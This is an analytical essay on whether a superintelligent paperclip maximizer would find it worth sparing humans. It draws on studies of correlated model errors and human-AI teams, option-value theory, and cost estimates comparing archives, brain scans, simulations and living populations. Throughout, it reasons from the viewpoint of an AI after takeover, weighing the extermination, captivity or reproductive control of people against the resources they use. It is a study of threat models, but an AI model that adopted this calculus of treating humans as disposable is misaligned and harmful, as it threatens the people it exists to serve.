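Today's language models give similar answers to open-ended requests. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 such requests to more than 70 models and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, while the average score for two different models answering the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success. Jiang and colleagues warn that a group of models may therefore lack real diversity.

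Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request will resemble each other. They found that even answers with different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief", typically score 0.70 to 0.72 for similarity. This does not explain all of the similarity in the original data, where pairs of answers scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs. Telling a model to write as a poet known for startling imagery made its answers more varied by the same kind of measure, but did not clearly increase the number of distinct ideas.

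Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may just reflect human habits. Nobody can tell without comparable data from people, which the original research lacks. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some but gave up because they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

Shared mistakes matter more to the ensemble argument than shared metaphors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. One pair with no publicly stated connection gave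 the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues also cite a study by Wenger and Kenett that, unlike theirs, included people. It found that language models' answers to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

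This is good evidence that adding another current chatbot brings less diversity than one might expect, but weaker evidence for keeping humans. People also choose tempting wrong options, and these models resemble each other partly because their developers use similar data and methods. A superintelligence could vary both. But if errors continue to converge as models improve, it would have to work harder to find an independent opinion.

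### Human-AI teams

Research on human-AI teams tests more directly whether humans add anything to a capable AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The teams did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Teams beat the human by 0.46 standard deviations when the human was the stronger partner, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was stronger.

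Two tasks from one of these experiments show the pattern. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together only 69 per cent. In identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the same kind of AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. The birdwatchers evidently made different mistakes from the AI and knew enough about birds to judge when it was wrong.

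Newer systems have not changed the overall result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect and analyse experiments with generative AI. In the 171 comparisons that included AI alone, human-AI teams performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better partner alone. Teams in which humans and AI handled different parts of the task did better, though the analysis cannot show that dividing the work was the cause.

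These results can be reconciled with the calculation above, in which a second opinion always helps a little. The calculation assumes that each opinion gets the best possible weight, but in over 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis a human made the final decision. People who are much less accurate than the AI should almost always defer to it, and often they don't. A superintelligence would make its own decisions and could give human advice whatever weight it deserved. The experiments therefore show that humans make poor supervisors of a stronger AI, but not whether the AI could use them as minor advisers.

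Human advice also loses much of its value if the adviser has seen the system's answer first. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The experiment did not compare radiologists and AI working together with an AI alone, but it shows that people can end up repeating an AI's answer instead of giving an independent opinion. A superintelligence could avoid this by asking people for their opinions before giving its own.

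Chess has the longest record of humans and programs working as teams. In eight tournaments between 2005 and 2008, these teams consistently took first place, although the programs alone were already superhuman. The essay *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) says that such teams could beat programs for about ten years after Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997, and concludes that the human no longer adds anything.

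Correspondence chess, in which players may use computers, lets a human contribute for longer. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) how he used to win by finding moves that the programs of the time had missed. Against a Russian champion in 2017, he played a move that seemed to lose a piece but was winning. He won his world title with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Strong events now regularly end without a single win, partly because games between near-perfect players tend to be drawn. These draws make any remaining human contribution hard to see.

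Ciancarini and Pareschi suggest that the decline occurs because, as the machine's moves improve, a human has fewer chances to correct a move but just as many chances to spoil one. They add that human skill can still be useful in choosing and tuning the programs. That may be true of chess engines, which cannot tune themselves, but a superintelligence would presumably do this better than people too.

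*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) suggests that a weaker partner may still contribute to a team. The experiment paired Maia, a chess program that imitates human players, with Leela, which had learned entirely from self-play. When the two chose different moves, a third program, the manager, picked between them. With partners of similar strength, the team scored up to 0.54 against a common opponent, where 1 is a win in every game, while Maia alone scored 0.40 and Leela 0.35. The benefit shrank as Leela grew stronger, and at the larger gaps in strength no realistic manager gained anything from Maia.

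An oracle manager that could simulate the opponent's replies still gained a good deal. It rarely chose the move of Maia, the weaker player, so Maia's value lay in a few important decisions that the other managers could not identify. This is the most encouraging result for the diversity argument, because it suggests that a much weaker mind can sometimes see what a stronger one misses. But Maia is a program that learned from records of human games, so the team got its human-like suggestions without a living player.

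### Minds built to be different

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares grant for the sake of argument that a superintelligence would benefit from a variety of perspectives. They reply that it would get more variety from AI minds it designed to differ from one another, and that running them would take much less energy than keeping humans. The chess engines Maia and Leela are a small example of such design. They play very differently because their developers trained Maia only on human games and Leela on none.

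A commenter's objection to *AI Needs Us* is that a superintelligence could make things better suited to almost any purpose than a relic like humanity, and this applies to advisers too. The commenter makes an exception for purposes that refer to humanity or the past, which matters because a newly designed mind cannot report what it was like to grow up in Lagos. But the exception does not cover advice about making paperclips, which is what the paperclip maximizer wants.

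One reply is that a designer cannot build in what it does not know it lacks. *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation*, an open letter to a machine that may be simulating us, develops this point. A superintelligence could have blind spots left by chance or by engineers who steered it away from certain topics, and it might be unable to detect them. The letter gives the example of a Go program in the style of AlphaZero that blundered when researchers added one or two meaningless stones. One of the letter's writers felt that his thinking was intact after a stroke, but still asked relatives to watch for lapses he might miss.

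The stroke patient's request makes sense because his relatives had not had the same stroke. Humans are less independent of an AI that learned from human writing, because the AI may have inherited their blind spots along with their knowledge. Humans would be most useful for finding faults that arose later, in training or when the system redesigned itself.

A designer can also produce a mind that knows things the designer does not. DeepMind's developers gave AlphaZero the rules and a way to learn, and the program found concepts by playing that they had not put in and that grandmasters later learned from it. A superintelligence could likewise train many minds on different data, with different learning methods, and have them look for its mistakes. In the Go example, the outsiders found the fault by altering positions and watching for blunders, which a program can do.

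The remaining worry in the reply is that the advisers would share an origin. If the superintelligence chooses every way in which they differ, they may all share an assumption that it never thought to vary. Human minds did not come from that process, so people might notice it. Such a fault could be rare and still do more harm than all the system's everyday errors, in which case the 0.25 per cent figure would understate what humans are worth. But people would also raise many false alarms, and the system would have to recognise the one correct warning while still holding the assumption that it challenges.

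## The value of not destroying what cannot be restored

A system that cannot yet tell whether it will ever need humans could keep them while it finds out. If it spares them now, it can still kill them later, but once it kills them it may never get them back. Several writers treat this asymmetry as a reason to wait. Their argument requires only that humans have some chance of becoming useful later.

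Turchin uses the asymmetry to defend his wagers against the objection that they cancel out, since humans have a tiny chance of turning out to be vital but also a tiny chance of rebelling and ruining everything. He replies that the system can kill humans later if it finds a reason to, but it can use them later only if they still exist. He advises it to postpone every irreversible act until it has either finished improving itself or built a complete model of the universe. He adds that working out whether killing humans is wise would take a lot of computation. A young system might have to simulate other AIs and much of the universe, so he thinks it would do better to leave humans alone and answer the question once it fills a galaxy.

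James Miller and his three co-authors make a similar case in their open letter. A system that plans to turn whole planets into computers should expect to learn far more than it knows now, so it should keep its choices open until it has. They accept that it might be able to bring humans back, but doubt that this would take fewer resources than sparing them, and warn that resurrected humans would trust it less. They also offer to help it learn, saying that people, given a few centuries, would build machines to search for ways humans could be valuable to it. In the revised letter, Chakrabarti asks only for a delay, perhaps of hundreds of years.

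Sparing humans is not entirely reversible either, because people might switch the system off or build a rival, and it could not undo that. Turchin answers that the system could make this risk as small as it liked, which is plausible for a mature superintelligence but less so for a young one. He also writes that a system that kills humanity loses half of its possible options, but the number of options matters little. Someone who throws out a jar of rusty screws gives up every future use of them and usually loses nothing of value.

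### Good's theorem

The case for waiting rests on the value of information, which is how much better an agent expects to do if it learns something before it decides. Suppose a farmer can sow either wheat or rice, and a dry summer and a wet one are equally likely. Wheat earns £100 in a dry summer and £20 in a wet one, while rice earns £30 and £80. Wheat earns £60 on average and rice £55, so he sows wheat. If he gets a perfect forecast before sowing, he sows wheat for a dry summer and rice for a wet one and earns £90 on average, so the forecast is worth £30 to him.

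In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers expected utility. Let P(e) be the probability of each possible answer e to some question, and EU(a | e) the expected utility of act a if the answer is e. An agent that decides now can expect

max over a of [ Σ P(e) × EU(a | e) ],

while an agent that learns the answer first can expect

Σ P(e) × [ max over a of EU(a | e) ].

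The second amount cannot be smaller than the first because the agent can still choose the act it would have chosen without the answer, whatever the answer is. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

The proof depends on several assumptions, and in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* Schwarz calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false". Learning must take no time or resources, and it must not change the things the agent cares about. For example, a reader who learns the murderer's name in the first chapter enjoys the rest of the novel less, and a paperclip maximizer that surveyed an asteroid for iron might alert a rival to the asteroid.

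The agent must also still have the same choices after it learns the answer, and exterminating humans would remove some of them. If the farmer burns his rice seed in spring, the forecast becomes worthless because he will have to sow wheat anyway. He should therefore be willing to pay up to £30 to store the seed until the forecast arrives, even though he would sow wheat if he had to choose today. Similarly, the paperclip maximizer could have a reason to keep humans even if its best guess today is that it will never use them. How much it should give up to keep them depends on what it expects to learn.

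### Option value

Economists developed this idea in the 1970s to decide what to do with wild land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and work by Claude Henry from the same year studied development that nobody could reverse. Suppose a dam would earn £100 million if built now and £90 million if built a year from now. There is a one-in-five chance that it would destroy a plant worth £300 million to medicine, and botanists will know in a year whether the plant is there.

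If the government had to choose for good today, it would build, because the valley is worth only £60 million on average. But if it waits for the botanists, it can save the valley if they find the plant and build the dam if they don't. It can then expect

0.2 × 300 + 0.8 × 90 = £132 million.

The botanists' report makes it worth waiting. Without it, a government that waited could earn at most £90 million, by building the dam a year late, so the report adds £42 million to the value of waiting. That £42 million is the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The report improves the overall decision by only £32 million, because without it the government would have built at once and earned £100 million. Hanemann (1989) shows in *Information and the concept of option value* that the two quantities are distinct, though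 one sets a bound on the other.

The OECD explains that quasi-option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. The government would have no need to wait if it could later drain the valley and recover the plant, or if the botanists were never going to report. A superintelligence that had already learned everything relevant about humans would also gain nothing by waiting, even if their extinction were irreversible.

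Costs can also be irreversible. The OECD's example is a fishing fleet, which an owner cannot easily convert to another use. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) compares the work on wild land with a similar theory of business investment, in which a firm can gain by delaying a project it could not undo. A paperclip maximizer that built habitats for humans would be making such an investment, because it could not recover the energy it had used to feed them if they later proved useless.

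In *Quasi-Option Value*, Hanemann (1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not the development went ahead. If development itself produces the information, the argument for waiting can weaken or even reverse. If engineers could find out what was in the valley only by starting to dig, for example, the government would have a reason to dig. Miller and his co-authors expect the system to learn a great deal from its planet-sized computers. If it needed the Earth to build them, sparing humans would slow the learning that was supposed to justify sparing them. But it could use other planets, and it could learn some facts about people only while people are alive.

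Hanemann adds in a later paper that some of the results change when a developer can choose any level of development between none and all. A superintelligence would have a similar choice about how many humans to keep. If it could discover the same uses from a small population as from a large one, it could preserve most of the option value with a fraction of the resources.

### Noah's ark

The argument that a superintelligence has reason to keep what it cannot restore applies to far more than humans. Nobody can restore an extinct beetle species or the exact arrangement of pebbles on a beach, and either might conceivably be useful. A system that preserved all such things would have almost no resources left for a goal such as making paperclips, so it needs a way to choose what to keep.

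Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, derived a rule for conserving species on a limited budget. Noah cannot fit every species on the ark, so he gives each one a score,

R = (D + U) × ΔP / C,

and boards those with the highest scores until the ark is full. Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman’s Noah’s Ark Problem* (2019) explains the terms. D is how distinctive the species is, measured for example by how far back it shares an ancestor with its nearest relative. U is its usefulness or appeal apart from that, ΔP is how much a place on the ark improves its chance of survival, and C is the cost of the place.

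Suppose Noah is choosing between a goat, a reptile with no living relatives and a beetle with many.

| | D | U | ΔP | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goat | 1 | 9 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| Reptile | 30 | 0 | 0.5 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Beetle | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 4 |

The beetle boards first because it takes up almost no room, and the reptile boards last because it takes up so much, even though it is by far the most distinctive. With a larger ark, Noah would take more species in the same order.

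Weitzman treats distinctiveness and usefulness separately. *What to Preserve* observes that people often say they want to save the whooping crane for the sake of diversity when they really mean that it is beautiful or majestic. Someone arguing for keeping humans can similarly confuse the two by concluding that humans are valuable because they are unlike anything else. Weitzman's Noah values distinctiveness for its own sake, but the paperclip maximizer would value it in humans only if it made them more likely to have something the maximizer needed and could not find elsewhere.

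Humans would also get less credit if the system already had detailed records of people and programs that imitated them. Living humans would then be less distinctive, just as the reptile would be if Noah had already boarded its cousin. Unlike Noah, who can use his space only to save species, the paperclip maximizer could use all its resources to make paperclips. Keeping humans would therefore have to be worth more to it than the paperclips it could make instead, as well as more than keeping beetles or other species.

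### Living people or an archive

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that humans will prove worth 1,000 units to the paperclip maximizer, where a unit might be a billion paperclips. Keeping them costs 5 units. The expected net gain is

0.01 × 1,000 − 5 = 5,

so the system keeps them. If the chance falls to 0.4 per cent, the gain becomes 4 − 5 = −1, and the reason for keeping them lapses. The break-even point is 0.5 per cent.

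Now suppose the system could make an archive from which it could later recreate people, if such a thing is possible. The archive costs 0.1 units and reconstruction costs 50, but the system pays for reconstruction only if it turns out to need humans. The expected net gain is

0.01 × (1,000 − 50) − 0.1 = 9.4.

The archive beats keeping people alive by 4.4 units. It preserves the option almost as well and costs far less to hold.

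Supporters of the argument have seen this possibility. Turchin asks a system that has decided to kill humanity to do it as late as possible and reversibly, for example by freezing or scanning people's brains. Miller and his co-authors ask it to make sure first that it can bring humans back. Both requests are sensible as a last resort, but they show how little the argument from irreversibility protects people once their deaths become reversible.

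For living people to win, the archive has to be a poor substitute or keeping people has to be very cheap. Let p be the chance that humans prove useful and V what they would then be worth. Let K be the cost of keeping them alive, A the cost of the archive and B the cost of bringing people back. Finally, let q be the share of the value that the reconstructed people would provide. Living people are worth pV − K, and the archive is worth p(qV − B) − A. Living people therefore win if

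K − A < p × [(1 − q)V + B].

In the example, the left side is 4.9 and the right side only 0.5, because perfect reconstruction makes q equal to 1. Any one of these changes would reverse the result:

- Keeping people alive costs less than 0.6 units.
- Reconstruction costs more than 490 units.
- Reconstructed people provide less than 56 per cent of the value.
- The chance that humans prove useful is above 9.8 per cent.

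The last condition applies because a higher chance makes the system more likely to have to spend resources on reconstruction. Although a higher chance also makes the archive more valuable, above 9.8 per cent it takes fewer resources to keep people alive from the start.

The formula assumes that the system is equally likely to discover a use for humans whether it has living people or only records. This may undervalue living people, because some uses might be discovered only when people did something nobody had foreseen. If the probability of discovering a valuable use is 1 per cent with living people but only 0.5 per cent with the archive, the archive's net gain falls to 4.65, slightly less than the net gain from keeping people alive. This is probably the best reply to the archive objection. It requires the system to expect surprises from people that it could not get by studying its records,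 and to expect those surprises to help it make paperclips.

### The squiggle maximizer's answer

One commenter answered the open letter in the role of a "squiggle maximizer", a system that wants only to make as many squiggles as possible. The commenter accepted the argument for the time being, agreeing that the system would probably keep humans "in some form" until it knew that they were no help, since this would take comparatively few resources. But the system's top priority would be working out a strategy, and it would eventually be able to think of everything and settle on the best plan. Its uncertainty would therefore protect humans only for a while. After that, it would keep them only if doing so led to more squiggles "for some more concrete reason".

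This fits the theory well. Option value comes from the prospect of learning, so it runs out when there is nothing left to learn. The farmer has no reason to keep storing his rice seed once he knows from the forecast that the summer will be dry.

One reply is that even a very capable system may never be certain that it has no use for humans, because it could always meet a new problem for which they turn out to matter. Turchin comes closest to this reply when he asks the system to wait until it has a complete model of the universe. That could take billions of years, and an agent inside the universe may never be sure that its model is complete.

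But the system does not need certainty to stop waiting. It only needs the chance that humans will prove useful to fall below the break-even point. Suppose the chance starts at 1 per cent, and the system runs a research programme that would find a use for humans 60 per cent of the time if there were one. If the programme finds nothing, the chance falls to

(0.01 × 0.4) / (0.01 × 0.4 + 0.99) ≈ 0.4 per cent.

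If keeping humans any longer would take another 5 units, the expected net gain is now −1. The system is still far from certain that humans have no use, since its research would have missed a real use 40 per cent of the time, but it has enough evidence to stop keeping them. People make the same kind of decision when they clear out an attic and throw away an old trunk because it probably won't come in useful, even though they can't be certain.

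Turchin has a better answer, that the disadvantages of keeping humans would shrink as well. He defines the value of preserving humanity as the uses the system might have for humans, plus what it might gain by satisfying the owners of a simulation or keeping its side of a deal, minus the risks humans pose and the value of their atoms and habitat. For humans to survive, this total has to stay positive at every moment. Turchin argues that it will, because a system that has colonised half the galaxy has little to fear from humans and little need of the Earth.

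Turchin is right that the danger from humans would shrink. But a paperclip maximizer would not value their resources less as it grew richer. A rich man may not bother to pick up a coin, because one more makes no difference to him. The maximizer wants every additional clip as much as the first, so land that could produce a billion clips is worth the same to it however many it already has. Turchin describes the comparison as one between two very small quantities. Without better estimates of both, it is hard to see why the benefit of keeping humans should always exceed the loss of clips.

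Turchin also suggests that a system could be unsure whether it has its own goal right, and this uncertainty might last longer. He argues that its creators know the correct version, so a system that killed them would never learn it. This would be a strong reason to keep them alive if the system aimed to do what they had meant. The paperclip maximizer's goal is to make paperclips, whatever its creators meant, so it would have no use for a correction.

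Another weakness, suggested by the commenter's phrase "in some form", is that a system that keeps humans only in case they prove useful has no reason to give them good lives in the meantime. In the discussion of the open letter, one reader worried that arguments of this kind might reduce the risk of extinction by increasing the risk of suffering. A system could make people suffer without setting out to, as factory farmers do with hens, so this worry remains even though Turchin is right that a paperclip maximizer would have little reason to torture people.

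### Humans as a backup

An archive works as insurance only if somebody can open it. If a disaster destroyed every working machine, the records might survive with nobody to read them, but living people could start again without outside help.

The novelist Vernor Vinge told an interviewer that humans would rebuild machines if all the existing ones disappeared. In a public talk, recounted in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (Vinge, 2007), he said he thought AIs would be wise enough to keep humans as a "fallback and backup", because people can function without massive connectivity. His host asked how long AIs would be smart enough to exterminate humanity but not yet wise enough to keep it. "About four hours," said Vinge. Even if he was right, AIs might make an irreversible mistake in that time.

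At first, humans would be much more than a backup. Turchin notes that a young AI that killed everyone would soon lose its electricity supply. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, one speaker gives a median estimate of 50 years before AI can manage without people, with a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never will. He bases this on his experience writing about robotics. Six years earlier he had reported that a delivery robot, a box on wheels that drives at four miles an hour, seemed about to appear everywhere, but it still hadn't. This is reasonable evidence that physical work is slow to automate, though a superintelligence could also work on the engineering itself. This dependence would protect people only until the machines could run and repair their own industry, and after that the system would need a reason to keep humans in reserve.

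A good backup should fail for different reasons from the thing it replaces. Humans would be a good backup in this respect, because a solar flare that burned out electrical equipment would leave most people physically unharmed. An essayist writing as A. Nobody argues that humans might survive as caretakers who would repair the system after a solar flare or an electromagnetic pulse. A commenter in another online discussion adds that humans have already started a technological civilisation, while other backup systems would probably be less well tested.

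The test took thousands of years, however, from the first farms to the first computers. Survivors could repeat the process faster with books and salvaged equipment, but only if enough of them still had the necessary skills. A population that had relied on machines for generations might have trouble growing its own food.

Humans would also have to build the right machine. Vinge argues that they would produce another machine civilisation, but the paperclip maximizer would need one that makes paperclips. People who had just escaped from such a system would be unlikely to build another, and might make something that opposed it. The system could leave them a sealed copy of itself and instructions for starting it, but would then have to trust them to follow the instructions. A. Nobody's answer is that the system would supply all their comfort and security, so that they would repair it for their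 own sake.

The stakes are high enough that even a poor backup could be worth having. Suppose the paperclip maximizer's whole future is worth 1,000,000 units, and there is a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that destroys all its working machines. It has sealed spares, but in 1 per cent of such disasters a shared fault destroys those too. If humans survive in half of these cases and restore the original system in a tenth of the cases they survive, keeping them adds

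0.01 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 5 units,

exactly what they cost in the earlier example. But the system could instead build a second set of spares to a different design. If these also survived in half of the cases, and always restored the system when they did, they would add 50 units. Once the system had them, humans would matter only in the cases where the new spares had failed as well. If the two failed independently, the value of keeping humans would fall to 2.5 units, which is less than their cost.

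Humans would win this comparison only if the system could not find another backup that failed as independently. It would have many to try, including machines kept switched off underground and copies of itself on other planets. Vinge recommended a similar strategy for people, saying in his talk that humanity's best hope for long-term survival was to build self-sufficient settlements away from the Earth.

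In *Living with AGI*, A. Nobody concedes that the system would not really need humans and could probably design something better for every task in the essay. At best, humans would provide redundancy, and the system might still decide that even a negligible chance of rebellion was too great a risk. To reduce that chance, it would keep as few people as possible, control whether they had children, and raise them to be unable to imagine any other life. A comment on the essay proposes several separate groups with different degrees of autonomy, so that the system would not depend on a single fragile one. That would at least give some people more freedom, and the system might have a practical reason to allow it, since, as A. Nobody admits, caretakers who had lost too much independence might be useless in the emergency it had kept them for.

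## Records, simulations or living people, and what each costs

A system that wanted to keep humans for their information could store some books and genomes, leave everyone living freely on Earth, or choose something in between. Turchin estimates how much matter some of these options would require, and rough arithmetic gives figures for the others.

| What the system keeps | What this preserves | What it loses | Matter tied up |
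|---|---|---|---|
| Writings, recordings and genomes | Whatever people recorded, and their inherited biology | Unrecorded memories and skills | Milligrams |
| A scan of every brain | Probably most memories and skills too | Anything people would have done next | About 9 kilograms |
| Simulations of everyone | Behaviour in new situations | Whatever the simulation gets wrong | About 11 million tons, if computers are as compact as brains |
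| A small captive group | Living bodies, childhood, new ideas | Most individuals, most languages, large societies | Several thousand tons |
| Everyone, in space habitats | Every individual | Natural surroundings and the societies that grew up in them | 100 billion tons |
| Everyone, free on Earth | All of the above, and other species | Nothing at first | 6 × 10²¹ tons |

A paperclip weighs about a gram, so a paperclip maximizer could make a million clips from a ton of matter, assuming it can use every element. Storing the writings and genomes would take less matter than one clip, while preserving the Earth would mean making about 6 × 10²⁷ fewer clips.

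Living people could be worth more to a superintelligence than the resources needed to keep them alive, and it might still prefer a record of them, just as farmers replaced useful horses with cheaper tractors.

### Records and brain scans

A human genome has about three billion letters. At two bits per letter, it fits into 750 megabytes, and eight billion genomes fill 6 exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Turchin says that a few milligrams of advanced storage could hold exabytes. This is plausible, since DNA can hold nearly half an exabyte per milligram. At that density, all eight billion genomes would take about 13 milligrams, and much less if the system stored one genome in full and only the differences for everyone else.

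Genomes contain nothing that people learned during their lives. If the cook in Lyon never wrote down her soup recipe, the system would have to scan her brain to keep it.

A brain has very roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons. If five bytes are enough to record where each connection leads and how strong it is, one scan takes 500 terabytes. Scans of all eight billion people would take 4 × 10²⁴ bytes and, stored as densely as in DNA, weigh about 9 kilograms. A usable scan may need far more data, because the chemistry inside each neuron may matter too. But even with a thousand times as much data, the whole collection would weigh 9 tons, less than the 10 tons Turchin allows to house one living person.

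Scanning the brains would be harder than storing the scans, and a young system might not be able to do it. It could freeze the brains instead and scan them later, as Turchin suggests. At 1.4 kilograms each, they would weigh 11 million tons in total. Chemically preserved brains would not need refrigeration.

In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another page of the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say they think an AI is very unlikely to care about preserving its history in particular. If it did, they say, it might keep human brains "in amber", or a digital file of how people's atoms used to be arranged. Either would satisfy an interest in history without leaving anyone alive.

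Records can also last. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that advanced AI could preserve detailed statements of values perfectly far into the future, and other data should be no harder to keep. Suppose each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a given year. If the system keeps eleven copies and corrects them every year by majority vote, a bit goes wrong only when at least six copies flip together. The chance of this is about

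462 × (10⁻⁶)⁶ ≈ 5 × 10⁻³⁴,

where 462 is the number of ways to choose six copies out of eleven. The brain scans contain about 3 × 10²⁵ bits, so the system would lose one bit roughly every 70 million years. The eleven copies together would weigh about 100 kilograms. This assumes that the copies fail independently, so the system would have to store them far apart.

A living population is a much worse record than an archive, because it changes. English speakers now need notes to read Chaucer, who died in 1400. A superintelligence studying the people of the 2020s would learn more from an archive than from their distant descendants. It would need living people only to learn what humans might do next, and it might be able to learn even that from a simulation.

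### Simulated people

A scan records a person at one moment, but a system that could run the scan as a simulation would see how the person reacted to new situations. A brain uses about 20 watts, so eight billion use 160 billion watts. If simulations were as efficient as the brains they copied, running all of humanity would take about a millionth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Each simulated person would also need 1.4 kilograms of hardware, about one seven-thousandth of the mass Turchin allows for a living person.

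This leaves out the world around the simulated people. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Simulation Scenarios*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, doubts that anyone would be both able and willing to simulate billions of people together with their surroundings. The simulation would have to include details such as their hot showers, skateboard crashes and smoke inhalation. A simulator could save a lot of computation by leaving out the water and computing only what a hot shower does to a brain. That is harder for smoke, because the simulator would have to know how its chemicals affect brain cells. The computation required therefore depends heavily on how much detail the system needs, and nobody knows how much that is.

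Simulations would also let the system do things that it could not do with living people. Suppose it wants to see a thousand ways in which a century of history could have ended. Simulating each century in full would take 100,000 simulated years. But it could simulate the first 90 years once, save the result, and restart from there a thousand times with small changes. That would take

90 + 1,000 × 10 = 10,090

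simulated years, about a tenth as many. Nobody can restart a living society from a saved point. For a system that wants to know what causes what, this is a large advantage.

Godfrey-Smith gives only a 10 per cent probability to the view that a simulation could have roughly humanlike conscious experience. This matters to anyone hoping to survive as a simulation, but not to the paperclip maximizer, which needs simulated people only to behave like humans. Even if simulations felt nothing, the maximizer could replace humanity with them and still get the information it needs.

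### A few people or everyone

To estimate how much material it would take to house living people, Turchin starts from the International Space Station, which he puts at 300 tons for a crew of six, or 50 tons per person. He assumes an AI could build more efficiently and need only 10 tons per person. Eight billion people would then need 80 billion tons of habitat, which he rounds up to 100 billion. The people would weigh only about half a billion tons, so nearly all of the mass would be habitat.

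Ten tons may be too low. The space station depends on deliveries from Earth, while permanent habitats would need farms and thick radiation shielding. Even at 1,000 tons per person, everyone's habitats would take only about a billionth of the Earth's mass.

Turchin estimates that a small group would need one space base of several thousand tons or less. At 10 tons per person, 3,000 tons would house 300 people. They would give the system things no archive contains, such as children growing up and people having new ideas. But 300 people could hardly keep alive the world's 7,000 or so languages, and could not show how a city or a stock market works.

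Rare genes would disappear too. Each person carries two copies of a gene, so a group of 300 carries 600. If one copy in a thousand has some variant, the chance that a randomly chosen group lacks it is

(1 − 0.001)⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 55 per cent.

The system could fill this gap by keeping 13 milligrams of genomes alongside the group. Such records would make a small group more useful and weaken the case for keeping a large one.

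In a joke posted in reply to Sotala's 2012 request, *Wanted*, Lucas is right that humans can see the truth of sentences that machines cannot prove, and this ability comes from a soul. The machines therefore keep people captive in "truth farms", where they judge sentences of arithmetic for most of their lives, until the machines find a way to extract the soul.

Leaving everyone on Earth would require far more matter than any other option. The planet's mass is 6 × 10²¹ tons, which is 60 billion times the mass of Turchin's habitats and comes to 750 billion tons per person. Almost all of it is rock and metal that people never touch, but its gravity holds the air and oceans in place. Turchin estimates that Earth makes up half of the easily reachable solid matter in the inner Solar System.

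Turchin asks an AI to spend a millionth of its resources on humanity, which would not be enough to spare the Earth. A millionth of the 1.2 × 10²² tons of accessible matter is 1.2 × 10¹⁶ tons. That would build everyone's habitats more than 100,000 times over, but it is only one part in 500,000 of the Earth. Turchin also suggests, without deriving the figure, that humans may be worth 1 per cent of all the resources available to an AI. That is far more than the habitats need but far less than the Earth, which makes up about half the accessible matter. An AI could spare the Earth for 1 per cent of its total only if it counted on the resources of many other stars.

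Turchin accepts that the Earth is doomed if the system is in a hurry to build a Dyson sphere, a swarm of collectors that captures nearly all the Sun's light. He adds that even a benevolent AI might be in a hurry. But he gives two reasons to leave the planet alone. It may be one of the most unusual planets in the universe, and its strong gravity makes it a worse place to mine than the asteroids.

The first reason applies mainly to the surface. Almost all known life exists within about five kilometres of it, a layer with roughly a thousandth of the Earth's mass, and the system could record most of what is there before it dug. Gravity is a better reason, but only for a time. The asteroids have less than a thousandth of the Earth's mass, so they would run out first. The energy needed to take apart a planet of mass M and radius R, if its density is even, is

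3GM² / 5R,

where G is the gravitational constant. For the Earth this comes to about 2 × 10³² joules. The Sun gives off that much in about a week, so a system with a finished Dyson sphere would have plenty of energy for the job.

### The Earth's share of sunlight

The cost looks much smaller if we count light instead of matter. By the time sunlight reaches the Earth's orbit, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd², where d is the distance from the Sun, about 149.6 million kilometres. The Earth blocks a disc of area πR², where R is its radius, 6,371 kilometres. Its share is therefore

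πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² = (6,371 / 299,200,000)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion. It seems natural to hope that a superintelligence would leave a gap of this size in its Dyson sphere.

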